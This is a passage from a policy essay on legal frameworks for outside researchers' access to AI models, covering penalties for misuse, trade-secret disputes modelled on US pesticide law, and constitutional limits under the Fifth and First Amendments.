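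The threat of punishment adds some protection. ADRN (2015), a British network for research on government records, set out penalties for researchers who misused data, on top of any criminal ones. In AI research, a team that leaked a secret could lose its access and pay damages, and its university could lose the right to sponsor others, which would give universities a reason to supervise their staff. Penalties do little to deter someone working for a foreign state, which is a good reason not to give any outside researcher the model weights.

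Protected testing would not need this much vetting, because the law would define good faith by what people do. It would protect an unpaid amateur who reported a way around a model's safeguards to the developer, but not someone who sold one to criminals, whatever their job.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Suppose the developer in the example about unopened web pages insists that its model's late increase in false claims is a trade secret. The developer knows best what a rival could learn from the finding, and it can decide in a day whether to redact it. But it also benefits from hiding an embarrassing result. Anthropic's terms for METR have this weakness because they give the company the final say on redactions.

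A regulator has less reason than the developer to hide the finding. It can read the disputed passage, compare it with what other developers have published and treat similar claims alike. But it may lack expertise or defer to an industry that its government wants to promote. A court is even more independent, but a judge would probably need expert witnesses to understand a dispute about training, and the model could be out of use before the case ends.

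US pesticide law combines the last two. It generally makes safety test results available to the public but keeps manufacturing processes secret. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to release something a company considers protected, it must give the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can go to court.

An AI law could follow this approach with a shorter deadline. The regulator would rule first, and the developer would then have ten working days to ask a court to stop publication. The team could publish the undisputed material in the meantime. A short wait is fair to the developer because a secret can't be made confidential again once it is published.

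The presumption that safety results are public may matter even more than who decides, because it limits disputes to whether a passage reveals how to build the model. A description of the training method that caused the false claims might reveal that.

### Limits in the US Constitution

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA data to get permission to sell pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use it to judge rivals' applications.

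The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing trade secrets submitted then could be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, the Court would not block the law, since Monsanto could seek compensation.

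A law that set access terms in advance for future models would therefore be safer than one that opened records developers had created under a promise of secrecy. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court described the licence to sell dangerous chemicals as a valuable benefit that Monsanto had received in return, and refused to treat permission to sell raisins the same way. No federal statute requires a licence to sell an AI model, so developers would argue they get nothing in return for their secrets.

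A trade secret loses its value as property when it reaches people who have no duty to keep it secret, so giving researchers access in a secure environment, under binding confidentiality, takes much less from the developer than publication does. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

A remote connection is also legally safer than a right to enter a developer's offices. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, even for limited hours. The ruling still allows the government to require inspections as a condition of a permit.

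The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually accept rules that require plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when a law demands a company's views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A law that made developers write essays on whether their models were biased would face similar legal problems. A request for logs or activations looks safer, because the developer hands over records and the researcher draws the conclusions. But *X Corp.* concerned reports rather than research access, so a court could treat access requests differently.

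The same amendment protects researchers, since courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. People who sign an agreement have weaker protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A researcher who accepted a review in exchange for internal access might also have to honour it, though Snepp had been a government employee with access to classified information.

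These objections barely apply to a law that only protects researchers from lawsuits over good-faith tests, because such a law reveals no secrets and requires no statement from the developer. A ban on closing researchers' accounts is slightly easier to challenge, since a developer could argue that the ban forces it to serve an unwanted customer, or that its model's answers are its own speech. The first argument is weaker for a service open to the public than for a private farm. The second is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

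A state could pass such a shield, but researchers would still face federal claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the ban on breaking digital locks unless Congress protected them too.
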